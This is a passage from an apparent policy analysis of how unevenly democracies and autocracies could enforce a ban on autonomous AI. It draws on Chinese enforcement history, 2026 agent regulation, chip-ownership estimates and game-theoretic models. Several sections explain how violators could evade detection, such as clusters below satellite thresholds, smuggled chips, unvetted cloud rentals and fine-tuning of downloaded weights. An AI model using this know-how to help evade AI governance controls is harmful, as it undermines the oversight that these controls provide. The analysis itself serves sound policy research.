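Beijing eventually noticed the mining in Xinjiang, and inspectors went there in December 2025. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cited industry sources who said that about 100 EH/s was going offline on the central government's initiative. That figure was probably much too high. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) compared the hashrates of individual pools and found that the biggest drops were in pools serving North America, where a cold snap had caused power cuts that same weekend. The lasting loss was closer to 20 EH/s, or about a seventh of China's mining. Some miners may have switched off during the inspections and quietly restarted afterwards. The authorities had tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long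 as operators kept a low profile, but some had boasted about it on social media, which may have provoked the inspections.

Enforcement seems to have had some effect since then. China's hashrate fell by about 21 percent between October 2025 and June 2026, compared with 11 percent in the United States. Philpot attributes China's losses to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but the price of Bitcoin also halved over roughly the same period, which made older machines unprofitable everywhere, so perhaps half of China's decline was unrelated to enforcement. Five years after the ban, China was still the world's third-largest mining country.

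### The return of a banned chemical

CFC-11, a gas that factories once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, required China and other developing countries to end production by 2010. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The only good explanation was that world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, probably because somebody was making the gas again.

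In 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined weather models with readings from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which sample air blowing in from the mainland. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase. Most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei, the provinces whose governments were disabling air monitors in the same years. Manufacturers were fairly open about the offence. When campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency approached Chinese foam manufacturers in 2018, many said that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

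Beijing ordered inspections of the foam industry, and the emissions fell quickly. Park and colleagues found in 2021 that eastern China had emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, around 10,000 tonnes less than its yearly average for 2014–2017 and no more than before the illegal production began. Local officials had missed or ignored that production for about five years, but the central government had largely ended it little more than a year after foreign scientists published their results.

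The speed of that clean-up is good evidence that Beijing can enforce a treaty when it wants to, including against small private companies, but the five years before it are good evidence that Beijing may not know about violations or may not try to find out. The outside measurements mattered a great deal because no official in Shandong could tamper with a monitor on Jeju. An AI treaty would lack a comparable instrument, since satellites can detect a large data centre but not which programs its computers are running.

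### China's treatment of AI agents in 2026

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates technology, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the country's AI rules, as enforced, mostly encourage the industry, although outsiders often describe them as strict. For example, when regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, the draft required companies to ensure that their models' output was true. The final version, issued three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems that a company did not offer to the public. Zhang thinks this leniency gives Chinese firms a short-term advantage but increases the risk of accidents. A government that had signed a ban could presumably choose to be stricter, but it would be asking regulators to penalize companies they had spent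 years helping.

AI agents became a craze in China in early 2026 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model operate a user's computer. Fortune (2026) reported that within a few weeks the country's biggest cloud companies had adopted it or released products based on it. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that in March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. Some of these agencies and companies told staff who had already installed it to tell their superiors, so that it could be checked for security risks. Tom's Hardware reported an official warning that connecting OpenClaw to messaging apps could let it read, alter and delete too many of a user's files.

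That same week, local governments were proposing subsidies for people who built things with OpenClaw. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures on 7 March offering up to 2 million yuan for a project and up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in seed funding. Two days later, a development zone in Wuxi proposed subsidies of up to 5 million yuan. Local governments had reason to be enthusiastic, since shares in MiniMax, a Chinese developer with its own version of OpenClaw, had risen by nearly 640 percent since its stock market listing two months earlier, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

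The warnings covered office computers in the state sector and the subsidies were for private start-ups, so the two policies did not really conflict. Beijing had no unified policy on agents at that point, and China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* describes the central authorities as tacitly allowing local experiments while they worried about security. The episode is better evidence of what local officials want than of defiance of Beijing, because they competed to subsidize a new kind of autonomous software when they had no clear orders.

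The guidelines issued in May also favoured growth. Three central bodies, including the internet regulator and the planning agency, issued them to promote the "standardized application and innovative development" of agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The regulator acknowledged that highly autonomous agents could leak private data, act without authorisation or malfunction, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). But the guidelines support a national target for agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027, as China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* explains. In June, a national standard gave agents digital identities, partly to make companies more willing to use them, according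 to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). These identities could also help a government later switch off agents whose makers had registered them honestly.

In July China made some large companies withdraw products that they called agents. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that by the 5th, ByteDance and Alibaba had announced that they would disable the custom agents in their chatbots, ahead of new rules on humanlike AI due to take effect on the 15th. The withdrawal was quick and thorough. ByteDance even set a date in October for permanently deleting users' data, according to Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. An analyst they interviewed thought the companies might also have wanted to drop products that made little money, in which case complying would have lost them little revenue.

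However, the July rules have little to do with autonomy. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and exempt work assistants, customer service and scientific research, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The rules would allow an agent to run someone's business for a week, as long as it did not also offer that kind of emotional interaction.

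Chinese developers also faced little visible scrutiny of their strongest models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* noted in July that Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a powerful model with public weights, with no apparent close examination by the government. It added that developers talk to regulators informally and would probably seek approval before releasing anything alarming, so some scrutiny may happen out of sight. China has a registration system for AI models, but it has concentrated on services that could influence public opinion.

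In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and 17 other organisations, led by a state research institute, signed a voluntary pact on AI agents. The pact commits them to improve security and user protection and to deploy agents in more industries faster, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A ban on autonomous AI would require the Chinese government to reverse a national target and close companies that Chinese cities had funded.

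### When Chinese enforcement would be strong

Beijing could probably stop China's large AI firms from openly selling autonomous AI within weeks. It has far more power over them than Washington has over Google or OpenAI. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Party committees inside many technology companies could report on the engineers' work if their members understood it. Chinese companies could not delay a ban by suing the government over free speech or by waiting for a friendlier president.

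It would be less certain to stop what those firms did in private. In 2023 security researchers found that the main app of Pinduoduo, one of China's biggest online retailers, exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. The app had hundreds of millions of users. A forbidden training run inside a lawful data centre would be harder to detect than a program on the public's phones, and a provincial government that saw the laboratory as its champion might not look hard for the run.

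Smaller violators would find it even easier to evade a ban. An inspector who finds a shed full of Bitcoin machines needs no further proof, because the machines do only one job, but AI chips also have lawful uses. Local governments with half-empty data centres would have a financial reason to rent them out without asking many questions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in a large part of the country's chip supply, and they took care to avoid leaving records, so Beijing may not know where all the chips are. Traders who hid shipments from American customs officers might also keep them off the register that the MIRI draft requires, particularly if registering the chips meant losing them.

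China's internet censorship is the best evidence that the state can sustain enforcement beyond temporary campaigns. It has policed the online speech of hundreds of millions of people for more than two decades without letting up for long. It can do this partly because it holds a fairly small number of platforms responsible for what their users post, and partly because the leadership regards organised opposition as a threat to its survival. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together to protest and left much criticism of the government alone.

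An AI ban could use the same method by making cloud companies, app stores and chip sellers answerable for what their customers do. If China's leaders came to see autonomous AI as a danger to their own rule, they would probably keep enforcing the ban, and more tightly than any democracy would, at least against people who used the big platforms. If they had signed mainly to please Washington, the ban would probably go more like the one on Bitcoin mining, where a dramatic crackdown in the first summer was followed by a slow return of mining in provinces with cheap electricity.

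## How much banned AI private actors could keep running

Democracies and autocracies could both probably stop large companies from openly selling autonomous AI, but both would struggle to find every small group running it. How much these groups matter depends first on how much computing power they have. At the end of 2025 they had little, because a few companies had bought most of the world's AI chips.

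### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of this compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Companies in mainland China had together bought just over 5 percent through official channels. Smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 9 percent.

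Governments own much less AI computing power than companies do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 large AI systems. It counts a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if it had both kinds of owner or was a private project that got more than a quarter of its money from a government. Companies' share of the computing power rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. For May 2025, Epoch AI put the private share at 80 percent (with a 90 percent range of 69 to 87), the mixed share at 11 percent and the public share at 9 percent.

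These systems make up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI capacity, but counting the rest would probably lower the public share, since governments tend to announce their supercomputers and companies often don't. The most expensive government machines that Pilz and colleagues found, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, while Elon Musk's company xAI spent about $7 billion on the hardware for its Colossus data centre.

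About three-quarters of the capacity in the dataset was in the United States, so the worldwide split roughly reflects American ownership. It is less reliable for China, where private and state ownership overlap. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together and warns that the category does not mean government ownership. WireScreen (2026), a business-data firm, traced the investors behind AI developer Moonshot's Beijing company and found that 18 government bodies held a combined 18.1 percent. None appeared on the direct share register, because all had invested through funds or partnerships. Technology firms and state-owned enterprises are leading the development of AI computing centres in more than 30 Chinese cities, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*.

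### What a government could close quickly

Even fewer companies build the most capable models than own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading American developers were using in December 2025. The median estimates are about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some of these estimates are loose, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

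OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If either lab defied a ban, the US government could order those few companies to cut off its access. It could also take over the labs, which would make their work a state programme. China's government could do the same to its own large firms, so democracies and autocracies should have similar success in enforcing a ban on large firms if their leaders want it to work.

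Closing the five leading labs would leave most of the world's AI compute running, since together they probably used less than half of it (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). The rest does things like choosing posts and advertisements for social media users or running models for cloud customers. Nearly all of this would be lawful under a ban on autonomous AI, but a cloud company with many thousands of customers might rent chips to a violator without knowing it. Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and what they intend to run. This may be the cheapest way to stop a private violator who owns no chips, but only two of the eight enforcement proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would require checks on customers.

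New chips are also fairly easy to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they use, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, think governments could track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, or stop production. Most of these companies are in democracies. The main exception is China's own chips, and during 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China. Other countries would depend on Beijing to account for those chips or to let inspectors into the factories.

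### The chips that outsiders cannot place

If governments tracked every new chip, private violators would have to rely on chips sold before the ban. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how many of those might escape notice. They started from Epoch AI's ownership data, which counts chips in H100-equivalents:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies identified by name, mostly the five American giants | 15.7 million | 78% |
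| Chinese companies, counted as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

"Everyone else" includes both known and unknown owners, among them dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that bought their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the second and third rows, leaving about a million, or 5 percent of the total, with no known owner. They worked from public sources, and a government that could demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors would trace more, at least among chips that changed hands legally.

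Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips have been smuggled into China. Many of these may be among the million chips that researchers can't account for, although some probably passed through companies already counted as owners. If the overlap is large, much of the unaccounted-for compute is in an autocracy, which would count against the claim that uneven enforcement leaves more banned activity in democracies.

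Another estimate of the remainder is smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads a group that published a plan for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he estimated that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The remaining 1 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, roughly the capacity of Colossus in March 2025, when it was the largest AI system in the world. Those chips would be far less useful scattered among hundreds of owners than in a single building. The two estimates also measure different things, since a data centre can be large and easy to see even if nobody has published its owner's name.

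Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had matched about 15 percent of the world's chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test, it found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat 10 megawatts as the point below which detection becomes much less reliable. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners were determined to conceal them.

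Few private violators could afford a secret facility with 10,000 H100 chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen, the chips would cost more than $300 million, and the owner would need a staff who all kept quiet. Governments are more plausible owners of secret facilities that size. A hundred chips would cost about $3 million, which a start-up or a successful criminal gang could afford.

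How much an undetected group could do with its chips depends heavily on the ban's limits. Four of the eight proposals cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At full capacity, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest cap, MIRI's, in a little over a day and the highest, Aguirre's, in about three years. A hundred H100s would take about four months to reach MIRI's cap and more than 300 years to reach Aguirre's. Real training runs don't use chips at full capacity, so they would take perhaps two or three times as long. Small private groups would therefore pose almost no problem at first under Aguirre's cap. Under MIRI's, several thousand groups might have enough money to break the rules, though very few would have the skill or the motive.

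### Why a small number of chips will do more each year

A fixed number of chips becomes more useful as researchers find better ways to train models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly this happens. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by nearly two-thirds each year. Progress may be faster now, because AI companies have since automated part of their own research.

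Suppose, for illustration, that a banned project needs 10,000 H100s on the day the ban begins, just enough for satellites to find it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the project will need only 100 after about 4.2 years. The table also shows how long this would take at each end of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Chips needed for the same result | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 14 months |
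|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | at the start | at the start | at the start |
| 1,000 (about 1 megawatt) | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 100 (about 0.1 megawatts) | 4.2 years | 2.8 years | 7.8 years |
| 16 (the MIRI draft's limit for unregistered clusters) | 5.9 years | 3.9 years | 10.8 years |

So the project would almost immediately drop below the size that satellites reliably detect, and in about six years it could run on a cluster small enough to need no registration. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as these requirements shrink. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had listed algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification and thought governments might have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as large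 ones.

The illustration probably understates the difficulty for a small group. Some of the most important algorithmic improvements depend on scale, so their benefit in very large training runs may not carry over to small ones. A threefold average drawn partly from the industry's biggest models could therefore overstate the gain for a group with a hundred chips. The group would also need to learn the new methods, which companies increasingly keep secret.

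A ban might slow the improvement itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher guesses that outlawing research into more capable AI would cut total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall in the table would take about 42 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and the remaining few might concentrate on the best ideas.

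Enforcing a ban on research would also be hard. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to notice. They would also need unusual skills. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people would be worth monitoring, as long as humans still do most of the research. The scarcity of experts would matter less if AI systems took over the work, since copying a program is much easier than recruiting an expert.

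None of this slowing would happen under a ban that covered only autonomous AI and left research alone. Companies would still compete to make lawful tool AI cheaper, and a method that reduces the cost of training a chatbot generally reduces the cost of training an agent too, so violators would benefit from the improvements that companies published. The ban would therefore become harder to enforce at roughly the rate that the legal industry progressed.

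Better chips would have a similar effect if violators could get them. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power per watt of large AI systems had grown by a factor of about 1.34 each year. At that rate, a building that used 10 megawatts would hold the equivalent of about 34,000 H100s after 4.2 years. Tracking new chips would block most of this gain, even if it never found any old ones, because violators would be left with ageing hardware from before the ban.

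### Models that people have already downloaded

Many violators would not need to train a model, because they could use one whose weights were public before the ban began. Developers can take published weights off their websites, but they can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Those models would stay available permanently, and anyone with suitable hardware could turn one into an agent.

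The hardware need not be expensive. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, which cost about $2,500, matched the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier on benchmark tests. Small models may do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks, so the lag for useful autonomous work is probably longer. Even so, a hobbyist could soon have capabilities that only a few companies had a year or two before. Koopmanschap and Barten left gaming cards out of their chip counts, so the 20.2 million figure doesn't include this capacity.

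Violators could also improve a public model. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks at full capacity. Inspectors would have no routine reason to visit, so they would have to rely on a tip-off or the behaviour of the finished model.

Governments could at least forbid new releases, which would stop public models from improving except through this kind of tinkering. Most of that work would fall to China, since four of the five best open-weight models in mid-2026 came from Chinese developers, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland. Beijing could probably stop these companies quickly, but a ban in the United States might be delayed because the law is unsettled on whether model weights are protected speech. Once someone in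 either country posted a model, people everywhere could download it, except where a government blocked the site. China's internet censorship could keep most ordinary users from getting illegal models, but it wouldn't stop everyone who knows how to get around the filters.

### Whether the gap concerns only minor actors

One counterclaim is that uneven enforcement matters little because the private actors involved are too small to affect the balance of power. This is largely right about training new models when a ban begins. If both governments closed or controlled the big data centres, about 1 to 5 percent of the world's AI compute might remain untraced. Suppose that this share was the same in every country, that illegal work was spread evenly across all chips, and that an autocracy found all of its untraced chips while a democracy found none. The enforcement gap would still be at most 5 percentage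 points. In practice it would be smaller, because no autocracy would find every chip and most owners of untraced chips would have no interest in breaking the law.

The same reasoning does not apply to running existing models. If a ban forbids letting a downloaded model act on its own, anyone with a good gaming computer could violate it from the first day. Each violator would be a minor actor, but there could be a great many, and closing the large data centres would not stop them.

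The counterclaim also gets weaker for training over time. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and any competent government could inspect those on its territory. But after about four years, the illustrative project needs only 0.1 megawatts. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity. Policing at that scale depends on informants, local police, control of the internet and the power to search without much evidence, which are what differ most between democracies and autocracies. The enforcement gap between them would therefore probably be small in the first year or two of a ban and then grow, unless governments also slowed the research that makes small clusters more powerful.

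## How an enforcement gap changes relative power

If more illegal AI survived in democracies than in autocracies, either side could have gained power as a result. Illegal AI might strengthen the country where it runs by preserving skills and technology, or weaken it through accidents and crime. Both effects are also easy to confuse with the ban's own, larger effect on whichever country is ahead when the ban starts.

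### The lead that a perfect ban would take away

The United States leads in AI, so it has the most to lose from a ban that everybody obeys. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

Some invented numbers show how this differs from the effect of uneven enforcement. Suppose American AI capability stands at 100 before the ban and China's at 70. A perfectly enforced ban might lower them to 60 and 55, with the United States still ahead because it has more chips for running lawful tools. The American lead would shrink from 30 points to 5. Now suppose lax American policing lowers American capability by another 2 points, which reduces the lead to 3. Someone comparing the lead before and after might blame lax policing for the whole 27-point drop, although 25 of those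 points would have been lost even if every American firm had obeyed.

American politicians who oppose a moratorium on AI mostly focus on the lead the United States would lose to China. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The size of that loss is disputed. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down have misread China's capabilities. (The original missile gap was a Soviet lead that American politicians feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist.) *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on policing AI agreements through the chips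 themselves, assumes that the rough balance of power would survive if both sides complied in good faith.

That dispute matters a great deal to whether the United States should sign a ban, but it doesn't affect the claim about uneven enforcement. That claim concerns only the last 2 points, which might turn out to be a gain.

### Leaders who cannot deliver what they promise

The idea of involuntary defection comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), he compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. A leader faces foreign governments at one table and domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and an agreement has to satisfy both. Involuntary defection happens when the domestic groups refuse to go along with a promise that the leader meant to keep.

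Putnam called their consent "ratification", by which he meant any domestic decision that an agreement needs in order to work, not just a vote in the Senate. If a debtor country agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and its trade unions won't cooperate, ratification has failed. It would also fail if an AI laboratory went on training forbidden models after Congress had passed the ban.

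His main case was the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The other leaders worried less that Carter would cheat than that a hostile Congress would not let him deliver. The Germans and Japanese nevertheless carried out their parts more than six months before he acted. In April 1979 Carter chose to lift the controls gradually by administrative order, and prices reached world levels by October 1981, later than he had promised.

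Autocratic governments, too, can be unable to keep agreements they intend to keep. In 1930 Japan's armed forces had a special role, not granted by voters, in approving the London Naval Treaty. Chinese local governments played a similar part when they shielded polluting factories.

Weak control at home can even help a government in negotiations. During talks on the Panama Canal treaty, the US secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. A leader who can show that few deals would pass at home may get better terms, but also runs a greater risk of getting no deal. An American negotiator could argue that courts and Congress would never allow house-to-house searches for AI chips, and ask China for a treaty that didn't require them.

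Other governments may not believe a state that says it was unable to enforce the ban. Putnam noted that outsiders often struggle to tell involuntary defection from voluntary defection, partly because a cheat has good reason to pretend to be helpless. This would be especially hard with AI because, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) emphasises, private firms decide what frontier systems to build, how fast, and when to release them. Chinese officials who learned that an American laboratory was still training agents would have to guess whether the White House had been unable to stop it or had chosen not to.

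Beijing would have even more trouble making the same excuse. Foreigners tend to assume that little happens in Chinese industry without official consent, so they might see an illegal laboratory in Shenzhen as government policy even if nobody in Beijing knew about it. Each violation that came to light could therefore raise more foreign suspicion of an autocracy than of a democracy.

### A model of what obedience costs

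*Weak sovereignty and interstate war* (Wolford and Rider, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a government that must spend money to make its subjects obey an agreement. Two governments are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as territory or trading rights. The foreign government proposes to take a share. The home government can refuse, which means war, or accept and then decide how heavily to punish violators. Its subjects, who might be smugglers, soldiers or companies, then choose whether to obey.

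Wolford and Rider don't discuss AI, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Possible counterpart in an AI ban |
|---|---|---|
| x | share the foreign government takes; a higher x means harsher terms for the home country | how much the ban restricts |
| y | penalty that violators face | fines, prison, loss of chips |
| k | what each unit of penalty costs the home government | inspectors, court cases, lost votes |
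| v | how strongly harsh terms tempt subjects; their gain from violating is v times x | profit from forbidden systems |
| c | what violating costs subjects, apart from any penalty | hiding chips, paying staff to keep quiet |
| d | share of the harm from violations that falls on the home country | accidents and crime at home |

Subjects obey when the penalty at least cancels what they would gain:

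y ≥ vx − c

If v is 0.5, x is 0.6 and c is 0.2, violating gains 0.3 and costs 0.2, so the home government needs a penalty of 0.1. If the foreign government had asked for 0.4 or less, the gain would not have exceeded the cost, and the home government would have needed no penalty.

The government will pay for that penalty only if the expense, k times y, is less than its own share of the harm prevented. Suppose the violations would do the two countries 0.3 of harm in total, and k is 1. If half of the harm would fall at home, the government would spend 0.1 to avoid 0.15 of harm. If only a fifth would fall at home, spending 0.1 would avoid only 0.06, so the government lets its subjects break the treaty. It would also do so if half the harm fell at home but policing were twice as expensive. The same government with the same police might therefore enforce one treaty and neglect another. This blurs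 Putnam's distinction, since a government that is "unable" to enforce a treaty may simply find enforcement too expensive.

The foreign government can anticipate this, and its response depends partly on the home country's military strength. A militarily strong government can hold out for terms its subjects will tolerate, so it has little policing to do, while a weaker one has to accept terms that tempt its subjects to break the deal. The foreign government may then compensate the weak enforcer by offering more than the military balance would require, so that the home government can afford to enforce the deal. If policing is expensive and violations do little damage, the foreign government may instead demand harsh terms and accept some violations.

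War follows when peace is worse than fighting. For a government of middling strength, this happens when the policing needed would consume more than a war would destroy. For a very weak one, the violations must also do more harm than a war would. If a war would destroy 25% of what was at stake, violations that did harm equal to 15% of the stakes would not justify one, but violations that did harm equal to 40% might.

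Wolford and Rider illustrate war and compensation with one historical case each. In March 1916 the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico. Venustiano Carranza's government was fighting several rebel groups with an unreliable army and could not promise to stop him, so American troops crossed the border five days after the raid. They scattered Villa's forces but did not catch him. President Wilson decided to withdraw the troops in January 1917, once the raids had stopped and Carranza's soldiers had shown they could fight Villa near the border. Compensation worked at the end of the Cold War. Soviet soldiers in East Germany stood to lose their savings when West German marks replaced the local currency, and it was unclear whether they would obey an order to go home. West Germany let them exchange their money at two to one, paid just over a billion marks towards housing them in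 late 1990, and gave 12 billion more to build them homes in the Soviet Union.

In the model, weak enforcement can get a country better terms than it would otherwise receive, the opposite of what the claim about democracies predicts. But parts of the model fit AI badly. A militarily strong home country avoids the enforcement problem in the model because it gets a better deal, which gives its subjects less reason to cheat. American military strength wouldn't have that effect under an AI ban, because a trade concession to the United States wouldn't change an AI laboratory's reasons for breaking the ban. The model also has unruly subjects in only one of the two countries, whereas China and the United States would both have them. And Wolford and Rider assume that violations always hurt the country where they happen, but whether illegal AI would do so is the point in dispute.

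Offering concessions in return for enforcement would also be politically difficult. The closest idea under discussion is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends rejecting any such deal, even though it thinks China has begun to take extreme risks more seriously.

### From illegal AI to national power

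Illegal AI could affect the balance of power in at least five ways:

1. The country where it runs could use it.
2. That country could suffer the accidents and crimes it causes.
3. A rival could copy or buy it.
4. A rival could treat it as cheating, and leave the treaty or retaliate.
5. Suppressing it could cost the country money and civil liberties.

Simple arithmetic covers the first two. Let L be the extra capability that survives in a country because it enforces the ban less well than its rival does. Let m be the share of L that the country can put to use, h the harm that each unit does in total, and d the share of the harm that falls at home. The net effect on the country is

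L(m − dh)

The country gains from its own lax policing when m is greater than dh, and loses when m is less. Suppose h is 0.8 and L is 5 points on the scale used earlier. That value of L is probably high for the first years of a ban, when governments could trace nearly all the big chip clusters. The table shows the result for different values of m and d.

| Usable share (m) | Harm falling at home (d) | Effect on the lax country | Effect on its rival | Shift in relative power towards the lax country |
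|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −2.6 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

In the first three rows, half of the harm falls at home, so dh is 0.4. Compared with perfect enforcement, a democracy would be a point better off if it could use 60 percent of its illegal capability and a point worse off if it could use only 20 percent.

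The formula leaves out the harm done abroad, which also affects relative power. In the first row, the lax country loses 1 point but its rival loses 2, so the lax country's relative power rises. If the harm splits evenly, it cancels out, and whatever capability the country can use is a relative gain. A country falls behind through these two effects alone only if it suffers more than half of the harm and can't use much of the capability. When 90 percent of the harm falls at home and h is 0.8, the usable share has to be below 0.64 for the country to fall behind.

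So the claim holds only if illegal AI is fairly useless to a democratic government and dangerous mainly to that government's own citizens. Neither assumption is absurd, but nobody has measured either, and small changes in them reverse the conclusion.

### Whether democracies would get less use from it, or more harm

The table treats a unit of illegal AI as having the same effects wherever it runs. If the effects differ, the benefit has to be calculated separately for each country. For example, a democracy with 10 points of illegal capability that could use a fifth of it would get 2 points of benefit. An autocracy that enforced the ban more strictly and had only 5 points, but could use three-fifths of them, would get 3.

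An autocracy might well have the higher usable share. Its security services could find an illegal laboratory and offer to leave it alone in exchange for help, without courts objecting or newspapers reporting it. An American agency that did this would break American law, and its own staff might expose it. The American government now buys AI from companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites recent military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. A ban would prevent the government from buying autonomous systems this way. But a government that directs an illegal laboratory is running a state programme in violation of the treaty. An autocracy's advantage here would therefore come from its own cheating rather than from policing its citizens well.

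A country can benefit from violations of the ban without its government doing anything. A company that secretly let agents run its warehouses might cut its costs. If the treaty collapsed and everyone had to start again, researchers who had kept practising could help their country rebuild faster. This second benefit may be larger, and it doesn't depend much on the type of government.

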